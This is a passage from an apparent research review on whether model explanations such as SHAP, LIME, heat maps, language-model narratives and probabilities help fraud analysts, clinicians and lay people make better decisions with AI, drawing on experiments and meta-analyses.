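Analysts were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions when they had only the score, 27 per cent with SHAP, 33 per cent with TreeInterpreter and 36 per cent with LIME. They were less confident with random or irrelevant explanations than with real ones. They also rated the available information as worse with these explanations than when they had only the order details, even though those details were still on the screen. The analysts could evidently recognise a poor explanation, but this did not measurably change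 their decisions.

Practice alone does not explain the rise in confidence, because the random and irrelevant explanations came last. Practice is a bigger problem for measuring the score's effect on speed, because analysts always completed the stage with only order details first. The drop in escalations, counted at ten minutes each, accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved per order.

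Analysts were also slower with SHAP than with random features, but the time added for escalated orders accounts for the whole difference. The share of orders they escalated was two percentage points higher with SHAP, which added 12 seconds to its average time. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead suggest that analysts were slower because SHAP came first and they had not yet learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

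In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they dropped the explanations when these did not make sense, and another said they read and double-checked the explanations. The researchers think analysts would do less of this checking in normal work, so explanations might slow them less there.

### How much can three analysts show?

Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught about 37 of them with the score alone and about 29 with LIME. A difference of eight frauds matters to a retailer but can easily arise by chance. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 90 per cent intervals for the analysts' dollar regret of 6.8 to 11.2 per cent with the score and 7.8 to 11.6 per cent with SHAP. The experiment is therefore consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm from the explanations.

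The three analysts were the retailer's entire team for this work, so the researchers would have had to go elsewhere to recruit more. They randomized orders rather than analysts, and the slowdown remained after they adjusted for differences between the analysts. But the experiment cannot show whether a less experienced analyst would benefit more. The analysts also didn't get the feedback they normally receive on their decisions, which might have helped them learn when an explanation deserved attention.

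The uncertain scores also limit the conclusions. An explanation might be more useful when a model is confidently wrong because of one strange feature, but this retailer's analysts rarely see such orders.

Martin and colleagues investigated why the explanations had not helped by training simple models to detect fraud from the information the analysts had seen, with and without the explanations. They used 1,000 orders for training and 500 for testing. The models given explanations did not do significantly better. This is plausible, because an explanation calculated from the order and the fraud model contains no new facts about the customer. It could still direct an analyst's attention to the right part of a long record, but these simulations could not test that because a computer processes all 112 fields anyway.

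### Newer studies with professional users

A later Feedzai study, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), tested many more people. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and compared eight versions of the Shapley value with a condition that had no explanation. The eight versions differed in the reference they used, but all appeared in the same kind of chart.

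No version of the explanations significantly improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The choice of reference also affected how clear people found the explanations. Common measures of fidelity did not predict clarity or confidence, so a bank would have had no reason to expect its analysts to find the version with the best fidelity score clearer.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, or over-reliance, in these results. Higher confidence with unchanged accuracy is a reason to check for over-reliance, but it does not show that people accepted more of the model's mistakes. In the earlier experiment, analysts became more confident but did not escalate orders significantly more or less often. The newer study also included public data on maternal health, credit and income, so some of its reviews were unlike a fraud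 analyst's normal work.

The Singapore bank OCBC has tested explanations on live alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for detecting money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen money. Three full-time analysts used the system for a month. They had found the SHAP charts in an earlier version slow to read, and they preferred a written account of the main reasons.

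The share of alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61 per cent under the bank's old rules to 89 per cent, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. These are large improvements for the whole system, but the bank changed the model and the explanations together, so the effect of the explanations alone is unknown. The explanations could also raise the confirmation rate simply by persuading analysts, because the analysts who read them also decide whether an alert counts as confirmed. A later police finding or the judgment of a second analyst who had not seen the explanation would be a better check.

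Ratings by professionals do not solve this problem. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals gave higher ratings to explanations that presented a connected path of evidence than to lists of features. Their preference is useful to a designer, but the Feedzai analysts also gave good ratings to real explanations without making better decisions.

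### Stand-in tasks and help designed for the job

Experiments with volunteers and simplified tasks are much cheaper than experiments with fraud analysts. Researchers often ask the participants to predict the model's output instead of using it to make a decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite earlier work in which success at this prediction task did not show whether explanations would help people with the actual task. Fraud analysts do not need to predict the model's score because they can see it on the screen.

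Simplified tasks do not always favour explanations. In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe a test in which volunteers did a stand-in task for matching academic papers to reviewers. Volunteers who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than those who did not, though most of them thought the highlights helped. Another aid, which marked similar passages in the two documents but did not explain the model, improved decisions. Because this result also came from volunteers, Chen and Talwalkar plan to test the aid in a more realistic setting.

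The Feedzai analysts had similar ideas. They wanted to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions and how accurate earlier explanations had been, and one suggested putting all the important information in one window to avoid scrolling. Martin and colleagues found some support for a shorter display. When their simulated analysts saw the score and the six features in the explanation without the rest of the order, dollar regret rose only from 7.1 to 7.2 per cent with TreeInterpreter and from 8.1 to 9.7 per cent with SHAP. With LIME it rose from 10.3 to 15.2 per cent. A retailer could try the TreeInterpreter version with real analysts, keep the full record one click away, and measure whether they save time without missing more fraud.

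## Turning attribution scores into words

To write the kind of account that OCBC's fraud analysts preferred to SHAP charts, someone has to decide what readers need to know and put it in words they understand. That person is often a developer with no training in writing for the public.

### Developers writing for nurses and patients

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) tested how well developers do this and whether a policy helps them. The 194 participants were students in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. The course had taught them the usual explanation methods, and nearly two-thirds had already worked, interned or done research as data scientists.

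The assignment was to explain an imaginary low-cost device for detecting diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness. Nurses or volunteers would take it to mobile clinics and patients' homes. A model would grade the disease from 0 to 4 using an image of the eye and the patient's age and gender. Participants received a trained model and spent about eight hours writing a general explanation of the device, such as a handbook, and an explanation of a single result, such as a printed handout.

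In the first experiment, 124 participants each received one of six versions of a policy at random. The short versions used a sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* asking for plain-language documentation and clear explanations of outcomes. The long versions added specific requirements, such as describing the device's limitations, listing the personal data it used and writing at an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users. At each length, one version gave the policy's purpose as better collaboration between people and AI, one gave it as preserving people's dignity, and one gave no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their marks.

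In the second experiment, 70 students in another semester all worked under the long policy and got marks for complying with it. The researchers also told them to write the handbook for nurses or volunteers and the handout for patients.

The researchers checked compliance with nine of the policy's requirements. Separately, they looked for four faults that would make an explanation unsuitable for its readers. Two raters who judged the same 40 explanations agreed almost perfectly.

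The length of the policy and its stated purpose made little difference, but participants met most of the requirements more often when compliance earned marks. Even so, only 20 per cent stated which personal data the device had used, and 47 per cent explained how to report misuse or harm.

The most common fault was that only someone with machine-learning expertise could follow the explanation. This was true of 88 per cent of the patient explanations in the first experiment and 86 per cent in the second. Almost half of the patient explanations showed an eye with highlighted areas but did not explain what the highlighting meant. Some participants used terms such as "confusion matrix", and others gave patients long descriptions of surrogate models.

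Even an expert would have struggled to understand a few of the explanations. One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers, and another attributed a diagnosis to features with names such as "image_embedding_973". About a fifth of the patient explanations used medical terms, such as "microaneurysms", without defining them.

The fourth fault was ignoring how people would use the device. For example, some handbooks reported the model's accuracy for different groups but did not tell nurses to take more care with the groups for which it was less accurate. This was the only fault that became significantly less common when compliance earned marks. In the second experiment, it affected 24 per cent of the handbooks but 79 per cent of the patient handouts. The policy had called for limitations and ways to report harm, so even participants who were only trying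 to comply had to think about more than the model itself.

One of the better handouts began, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." It then described what the disease does to the eye and told the patient to see a specialist urgently. This summary contains no attribution. Nahar and colleagues found that even the good handouts contained far more than the clinicians they had spoken to would have wanted. Some explained how to read the highlighted image instead of leaving it out. A patient probably gains more from a clear next step and a number to call if she doubts the result than from a well-worded account of which pixels mattered.

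Only four patient explanations reached the required reading level, but the test is crude. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs from the length of the sentences and words:

$$\text{grade}=0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

The three-sentence summary in the better handout scores at about a grade 11 reading level. Replacing "proliferative diabetic retinopathy" with "eye disease" lowers it to about grade 8, but a patient may need the proper name to look up her condition or discuss it with a doctor.

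No nurses or patients judged the explanations, and professional developers would usually know more about medicine than these students. Besides changing the marking, the second experiment used a different class and told the students who the readers would be. But knowing the readers should have made the task easier, so the poor handouts are still good evidence that developers need more help than a policy gives them.

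The gap also appears among people who work with medical AI. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on a system's output, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures.

### Letting a language model write the explanation

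A lender that refuses thousands of applicants cannot have someone write each explanation by hand, but a language model can turn SHAP values into text automatically. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, give the language model:

- a description of the data and of what the prediction means
- an explanation of SHAP values
- the person's value for each feature, with the average or distribution among accepted people
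- the predicted probability and the cut-off for the decision
- the three features with the largest SHAP values, whether positive or negative
- instructions on content and style.

One resulting draft told a loan applicant that the requested 48-month loan was much longer than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. To check a draft, a second language model reads it without seeing the scores and records each feature's value, its importance rank and whether the draft presents it as raising or lowering the risk. An ordinary program can then compare this record with the scores. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposed this kind of check.

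Van den Bulck and colleagues applied it to five language models, using four public datasets on loans, employees, school pupils and law students. For each dataset, they trained a random forest and selected 100 people with unfavourable predictions. The table shows how often the explanations were correct when the prompt included characteristics such as sex, age or race, which the random forests had not used.

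| Language model | Feature values | Direction of effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | **98.6%** | **92.4%** |
| GPT-4.1 | **99.8%** | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

When each explanation covered three features, GPT-4o mini gave the wrong direction for almost one of them on average. In a US denial notice, such an error could breach the lender's duty to give accurate reasons. Stronger models than these five are now available and would probably make fewer mistakes, but a company that sends many routine letters may use a small one to save money.

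In 86 per cent of the errors of direction, the language model cited a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call statements that sound reasonable but contradict the scores "plausible falsehoods". In the German loan data, for example, having no checking account or a credit history labelled "critical" could lower the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly, while the two best models did so in 80 to 94 per cent of cases.

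Such errors can hide a model's oddities, as the medical constraints on the insulin explanations can. A letter that lists a "critical" credit history as a reason for refusal looks normal, so the lender's staff would not think to ask why the model treats that history as a good sign.

### When the scores contain no reason for the decision

In the school data, pupils whose predicted risk of failing was above 10 per cent would have to take remedial classes. For a third of the pupils in the sample, all three leading features had lowered the predicted risk. This can happen because standard SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, which may be well above the cut-off. If the average were 20 per cent, a pupil with a 12 per cent risk could have almost entirely favourable scores and still have to take the classes.

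An honest explanation would mention the low cut-off. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B instead presented favourable features as risks. For instance, they wrote to pupils who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The prompt was partly responsible, because it called for an explanation of an unfavourable decision but supplied three reasons against that decision.

The comparison figures in the prompt may cause similar confusion because they describe only accepted applicants, while the scores use a different reference. Suppose approved loans last 18 months on average and all requested loans average 21. A 20-month request may lower the predicted risk relative to the average applicant, yet seem too long compared with approved loans. Using the same comparison group for the scores and the text would remove this conflict.

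### Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

In the employee data, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted risk of leaving. GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this effect in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because the model associated longer experience with loyalty. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the explanations gave the correct direction for the most important feature for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men.

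The gap between younger and older employees was similar, and relabelling the younger ones as older left their explanations about as inaccurate as before. Removing sex or age from the prompt would not correct an error that depends on years of experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences in accuracy between groups, because they handled these cases correctly.

Other differences did depend on what the prompt disclosed. When the prompt included race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38 per cent of non-white law school applicants that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision, compared with only 12 per cent of white applicants. The statement was true, but it took up space in an explanation limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 15 per cent of the features outside the top three, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt left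 out race.

GPT-4o mini also gave a false cause in some explanations. When the prompt labelled a pupil's health as bad, the share of explanations that mentioned health rose from 2 to 44 per cent. In nearly half of its mentions of health, the model claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the prediction had not used it. Leaving such characteristics out of the prompt almost eliminated these mentions, so a company should include them only if the explanation needs them.

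### Checking and revising the draft

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses the check to correct drafts before anyone reads them. In one example, a draft about a pupil's exam gave the wrong value for how often the pupil went out, reversed the effect of weekend drinking and swapped the order of two features. The program lists the features with errors and the type of each error, a language model rewrites the text, and the check runs again.

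The experiment started with 100 explanations, the worst of four sets written by an older model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both checker and writer, the number containing an error fell from 30 to 6 after the first revision and to 3 after the last. The two versions that gave the writer explicit corrections did no better, ending with 8 and 9 faulty explanations.

He and Martens also tried adding a language model that suggested ways to improve the text's flow. This made the order of importance less accurate on four of the five datasets. The model could suggest moving sentences, and readers normally infer a feature's importance from its position. A company that polishes its explanations should therefore run the check again.

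The same kind of check guided the revisions and produced the final error count, so the results would omit any mistake it consistently missed. The checker sometimes misread a correct explanation as wrong, and He and Martens reduced these errors with a vote among five language models. They did not study faulty explanations that passed, because earlier validation had found none. Van den Bulck and colleagues manually reviewed their own checker and found that it had read 94 of 100 explanations entirely correctly.

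Vague language is another weakness. If an explanation mentions "many" absences without a number, He and Martens count the value as correct. This is reasonable when the reader doesn't need the number, but an applicant looking for an error in her file does, because "many" would not show her that the lender had recorded 30 missed payments instead of 3.

### A causal story that passes the check

Even an explanation with the right values, directions and order can contain a false statement. Suppose a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at 25 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the average patient. The difference comes from three measurements.

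| Measurement | Patient's value | Contribution to predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 88 mmHg | +12 points |
| Heart rate | 112 beats a minute | +6 points |
| Temperature | 36.8 °C | −3 points |

A cautious explanation would be "Low blood pressure raised the estimate most, followed by a fast heart rate. A normal temperature lowered it slightly." A more fluent one might be "An infection has lowered her blood pressure to 88, and her heart is beating at 112 to compensate, although at 36.8 degrees she has not yet developed a fever."

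The second version gives the values and the order correctly, and a checker would probably infer the right directions too. But it also claims that the patient has an infection, which lowered her blood pressure, and that her heart is compensating. The words "not yet" suggest that a fever is coming. The scores would be the same if she were bleeding internally or had taken too much blood pressure medicine, and a clinician who believed the story might look for the wrong problem.

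*Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a UK research hub on causality in healthcare AI, uses low blood pressure and sepsis to illustrate how naturally a clinician could make this inference from an attribution. A language model can now make it for her and present it as part of the explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues define a narrative as a story-like explanation that links features to the decision through cause and effect, so the format encourages adding such inferences.

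*How good is my story?* calls these additions assumptions and explores using perplexity to measure their plausibility. Perplexity is lower when a language model assigns a text a higher probability. He and Martens tried a similar measure and found the results uninformative. Even a good measure of plausibility would not solve the problem in the sepsis example, because the story about infection is the textbook one and would look plausible.

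A stricter check could list every claim with no matching entry in the table and require the writer to delete it or a clinician to confirm it. For three scores, a fixed sentence such as "low blood pressure raised the estimate by 12 points" may be enough. It is less pleasant to read but adds no medical claims.

### What doctors and patients prefer

Readers may well want to know what caused a decision. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients considered clinical scenarios. Both groups valued causal explanations, which identify what caused a condition, and mechanistic ones, which describe the process behind it. The patient stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

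SHAP values do not show the cause or mechanism of an illness, so a hospital that wants to explain either one needs separate medical evidence. It can get a counterfactual from the model alone, but that only describes how the model's output would change. For example, if a normal blood pressure reading would have prevented a sepsis alert, raising the patient's blood pressure would not necessarily cure the infection.

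Explanations in clinical language can also make doctors more willing to follow advice. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for surgery before and after seeing a system's advice. They accepted the advice more often when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values. Acceptance was correlated with trust and satisfaction, but none of the three is evidence that the doctors made better decisions.

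*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI) of Xu and colleagues' work on skin conditions, warns that a polished explanation can leave a patient convinced of a wrong diagnosis, which her doctor then has to talk her out of.

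## Written explanations, heat maps and probabilities compared

A doctor who follows advice more readily because it is well written may make better or worse decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared written explanations, heat maps and a display of the model's probabilities to find out which improve decisions. They used puzzles and logic questions with known answers.

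A language model generated the written explanations along with its answers, without using attribution scores. The explanations are arguments for those answers and may not describe how the model reached them.

### An answer first, then an explanation

In the first experiment, 27 people solved RAVEN matrices, grids of shapes with one panel missing. They chose the missing panel from eight options, first alone, then after seeing a model's answer, and then after seeing an explanation of that answer. The researchers paid them for each correct answer.

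For half of the session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answer and a few lines of reasoning. For the other half, DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, supplied the answer, with a heat map as the explanation. A program made the heat map by covering one small square of the image at a time and recording how much the score for the chosen answer changed.

| | Alone | With the model's answer | With the explanation too |
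|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the model's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. Some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, since no group took a third look without an explanation.

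The explanations did not help people notice errors either. Cohen and colleagues examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the model's. When the model was wrong, participants were right 34 per cent of the time both before and after the explanation. When the model was right, their accuracy fell from 65 to 62 per cent, a difference of three cases. Participants' initial confidence better predicted what they would do. The least confident switched to the model's answer 82 per cent of the time, and the most confident 36 per cent.

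### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In the second experiment, the researchers divided 100 people into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and another saw only a model's answer. The other three each saw the answer with one addition: a written explanation, a heat map or the probability that the model gave to each option. Everyone worked on the same number of hard puzzles, ten, which the researchers had selected so that the model was right on six.

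People working alone got 24.6 per cent right. The four groups with help got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences among them. Someone who copied every answer would have got 60 per cent.

The groups seemed to differ more in how often they corrected the model's mistakes. People with written explanations corrected 13 out of 80 (16.2 per cent), while people with probabilities corrected 30 out of 80 (37.5 per cent). But the differences across the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055).

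Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. The written explanations came from Claude and the probabilities from DCNet, and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group. The groups therefore saw different wrong answers, some of which may have been easier to spot. The probabilities also showed which option the model ranked second, so a person who doubted its first choice could try the second without solving the puzzle.

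In the third experiment, 80 people answered ten logic questions like those in the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers and again got six right.

| Information shown | Correct answers accepted | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | **89.2%** | **47.5%** | **72.5%** |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
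| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The written explanations clearly did best in this experiment. Only the group that saw ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the 60 per cent accuracy that participants could have reached by copying the model's answers, and even that group failed to correct more than half of the errors. Its advantage in accuracy over each of the other groups was statistically significant, but the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for accuracy as for errors corrected, so one of the two is probably a mistake. No group worked without help, so the experiment cannot show whether the other kinds of help were better than none.

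The first version of the paper, from April 2026, called its main finding a "persuasion paradox". It concluded that written explanations could make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their performance, and could sometimes worsen it. The revised version drops the phrase and concludes that no single kind of support is best for every task. It also presents the difference between 16.2 and 37.5 per cent as a description of these participants, not as an established effect. That reading is fairer, especially since written explanations helped a great deal in one of the paper's tasks.

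### When checking is easier than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers an account that could fit both results. A person who receives a model's answer can solve the task herself, check the answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting it takes no effort but risks a mistake. If reading and checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than solving the task.

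Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated model suggested one. In most experiments, the suggestion was right for 80 per cent of the mazes. People in pilot studies got 83.5 per cent right without the model, so copying it offered no advantage in accuracy.

The explanation was a coloured line from the start of the maze to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall. The researchers varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the payment.

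| What participants saw or were paid | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Coloured path in a 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 maze | No clear change from the suggestion alone |
| Coloured path in a 50 × 50 maze | Lower than with the suggestion alone |
| Path written out as "left, up, right" | Higher than with the coloured path, and no better than the suggestion alone |
| Path that changed colour after crossing a wall | Fell to zero among 15 people |
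| 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze | Lower |

A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the coloured path saves little work. In a large maze, checking whether the path crosses a wall is much easier than searching for the way out. Following a long list of directions is tedious, even though the list contains the same information as the path.

The effect of payment also makes sense, because if the model is wrong on a quarter of the mazes, checking its answer can earn a participant up to 12.5 cents a maze at the higher rate but only a quarter of a cent at the lower one. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up more in 25 × 25 mazes than in 10 × 10 mazes, and more for a coloured path than for a written explanation.

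The coloured path is an unusual explanation because it lets the reader confirm the answer without knowing anything about the model. There was no real model in these experiments, so the path could not have been faithful to one. Most post-hoc explanations describe the model's behaviour without letting the reader confirm its answer. A Shapley value shows how much a late payment moved the predicted risk, but not whether the applicant will default. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP gives users only a rough understanding of a model's output and does not necessarily tell them whether a prediction is true. On their account, attributions should therefore have small effects, like those among the fraud analysts and most of the clinicians.

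Attributions can help when they point to something the user can inspect. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared domain experts who saw a model's predictions with others who also saw heat maps. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heat maps. If a map marks a suspected fault, an inspector can check that spot. Similarly, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that explanations reduced over-reliance in an experiment where 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Full explanations worked better than partial ones.

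Judgements about things that have not happened yet are harder to check. iStart's news report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which evaluators screened real entries to a competition for projects with social benefits. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions. Adding written reasons made the evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations and less likely to challenge bad ones, but did not improve their decisions further. The reasons may have sounded sensible, but an evaluator could not quickly confirm that a project deserved to go through.

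### Does the account explain the logic questions?

Someone told that an LSAT argument confuses a cause with a coincidence can check this against the passage, but someone given a description of a visual pattern has to turn the words back into shapes and compare them with the grid. In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues proposed a similar reason for the different results, that translating words into shapes puts an extra load on memory.

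This is plausible, but Vasconcelos and colleagues used the same account to explain why explanations for LSAT questions had not reduced over-reliance in an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues. They suggested that those explanations were too complicated. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that experiment, and people who saw them again did much worse than people who saw ChatGPT-5's.

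Perhaps ChatGPT-5's explanations were easier to check. The researchers had asked it for one or two sentences on each of the four options, which would let a reader compare the case for its answer with the case for the others. But the expert explanations were also short, and nobody measured how much effort it took to check either kind. Unless researchers measure that effort separately, they can explain almost any result by saying afterwards that checking was easy or hard. They could time one group that only checks the explanations, then use those times to predict which explanations will help another group.

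A larger study also casts doubt on whether written reasoning generally helps with such questions. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people ten LSAT-style questions. Some saw only a language model's answer, while others also saw its reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards an answer, either in full or as a summary. Those who saw the summary performed about as well as those who saw only the answer. The studies do not directly contradict each other, because a summary of a trace differs from a comment on each option. Still, Cohen and colleagues found their large benefit in a group of only 20 people, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone designs a product around it.

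### What pooled studies find

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which reduces the influence of any one small group. To put different tasks on the same scale, researchers often use Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

$$g\approx\frac{\text{average score of people with AI}-\text{average score of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

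Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared people working with AI against people working alone, and against either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| Experiments included | Compared with the better of the two alone | Compared with people alone |
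|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI was better alone | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People were better alone | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| AI output came with an explanation | −0.25 | 0.62 |
| No explanation | −0.21 | 0.65 |
| AI output came with its confidence | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| No confidence shown | −0.29 | 0.66 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing an improvement over people alone were more likely to be published, so the 0.64 estimate of that improvement may be too high.

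Explanations made almost no difference on either comparison. Showing the model's confidence looked slightly more promising when the standard was the person or the model alone, whichever did better, but the difference was not significant. Both results come from comparing separate experiments, which also used different tasks, models and participants. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, a real benefit could be hidden.

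A better comparison uses the same task with and without explanations. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled studies that allowed this comparison. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), they found no significant difference between people who saw explanations and those who saw only the AI's output.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), the latest meta-analysis, covers 4,589 participants. It compares people who had AI advice with explanations to people who had no help, so the measured effect includes that of the advice itself. In an earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2025), Haag found that people did better with explained advice but that the explanations were "not the decisive driver". The type of explanation hardly mattered, but the size of the effect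 depended on the studies' risk of bias.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), a single experiment, also found that predictions made participants more accurate and that explanations had no clear further effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should focus less on explanations and more on how to divide tasks between people and AI. That is sound advice for anyone hoping that explanations in general will improve decisions. But an average effect near zero can include both explanations that people can use to check an answer and explanations that they can't. It can also hide opposite effects within a single experiment. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 257 medical students, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered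 it when the AI was wrong.

### When copying the model is the best strategy

Many experiments cannot show that an explanation helps people judge a model's advice, because the model is so much better than they are that judging hardly pays. If the model is right with probability *p*, and people accept a share *a* of its correct answers and correct a share *r* of its errors, then

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r$$

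Someone who copies every answer has *a* = 1 and *r* = 0, so her accuracy is the model's, *p*. Suppose the model is right 95 per cent of the time. A person who corrects every error gains five points over copying, but loses all five if she also rejects one in 19 correct answers. An explanation that makes her accept everything could therefore raise her accuracy more than one that makes her better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

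Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from the same study in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by copying it. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. A persuasive but empty explanation could have raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by up to four percentage points by getting people to stop disagreeing with the AI, but it would have lowered accuracy on the birds.

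Which kind of support works better can depend on the model's accuracy, so a result obtained at one level of accuracy may not hold at another. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, people with written explanations accepted 84.2 per cent of the model's correct answers, compared with 75.8 per cent for people with probabilities. The model was right 60 per cent of the time, and the probability group was still more accurate overall, by 60.5 to 57 per cent, because it corrected more of the model's errors. If both groups had behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 per cent of the time, the group with written explanations would have been more accurate, by about 77 to 72 per cent. The groups would tie with a model that was right about 72 per cent of the time. However, people might trust a better model more, and these differences may be due to chance.

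Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the model's accuracy to people's. This design is good for testing whether explanations improve judgement, but it is less informative about workplaces where the model is much better than the staff. The experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis date from before July 2023. Models have improved much since then, so copying the model is probably now the best strategy for more tasks. Where the model is much better than the staff, an employer should first ask whether having a person review every case improves the results, and only then what to show the reviewer.

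### Using probabilities instead of reasons

A probability can help an operator decide which answers to check if it is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. Ideally it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers given a probability of 80 per cent are right. Neither set of probabilities in Cohen and colleagues' experiments was calibrated. For the visual puzzles, they came directly from DCNet's output scores and still tracked its accuracy fairly well, according to the first version of the paper. For the logic questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 how confident it was, and it often gave very high figures whether it was right or wrong. This may be why the probabilities did not help with the logic questions.

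People may not use probabilities well even when they are informative. Participants who saw DCNet's probabilities rejected about a quarter of its correct answers. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent if a program had accepted the model's answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than ten percentage points apart, and had otherwise kept the participant's answer. The gain would have come entirely from accepting more of the model's correct answers (95 per cent instead of 75.8), since the share of its errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5 to 31.2 per cent.

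This was a calculation from existing answers, and people might answer differently if they knew that a program had given them only the uncertain cases. But Hemmer and colleagues did divide the work in advance, in an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. A model estimated which images it would classify better than a person, classified those and passed the rest to people. Together they got 84 per cent right, compared with 75 for AI alone and 67 for people alone.

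Dividing the work this way suits large numbers of routine cases, but nobody gets a chance to catch errors the model is confident about. A company could have staff check a random sample of the cases the program accepts, without showing them the model's answer first. Probabilities are also of little use to the people affected by a decision. A refused applicant who learns that the model was 92 per cent sure still does not know whether her file contains a mistake.

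## Showing users what a language model represents internally

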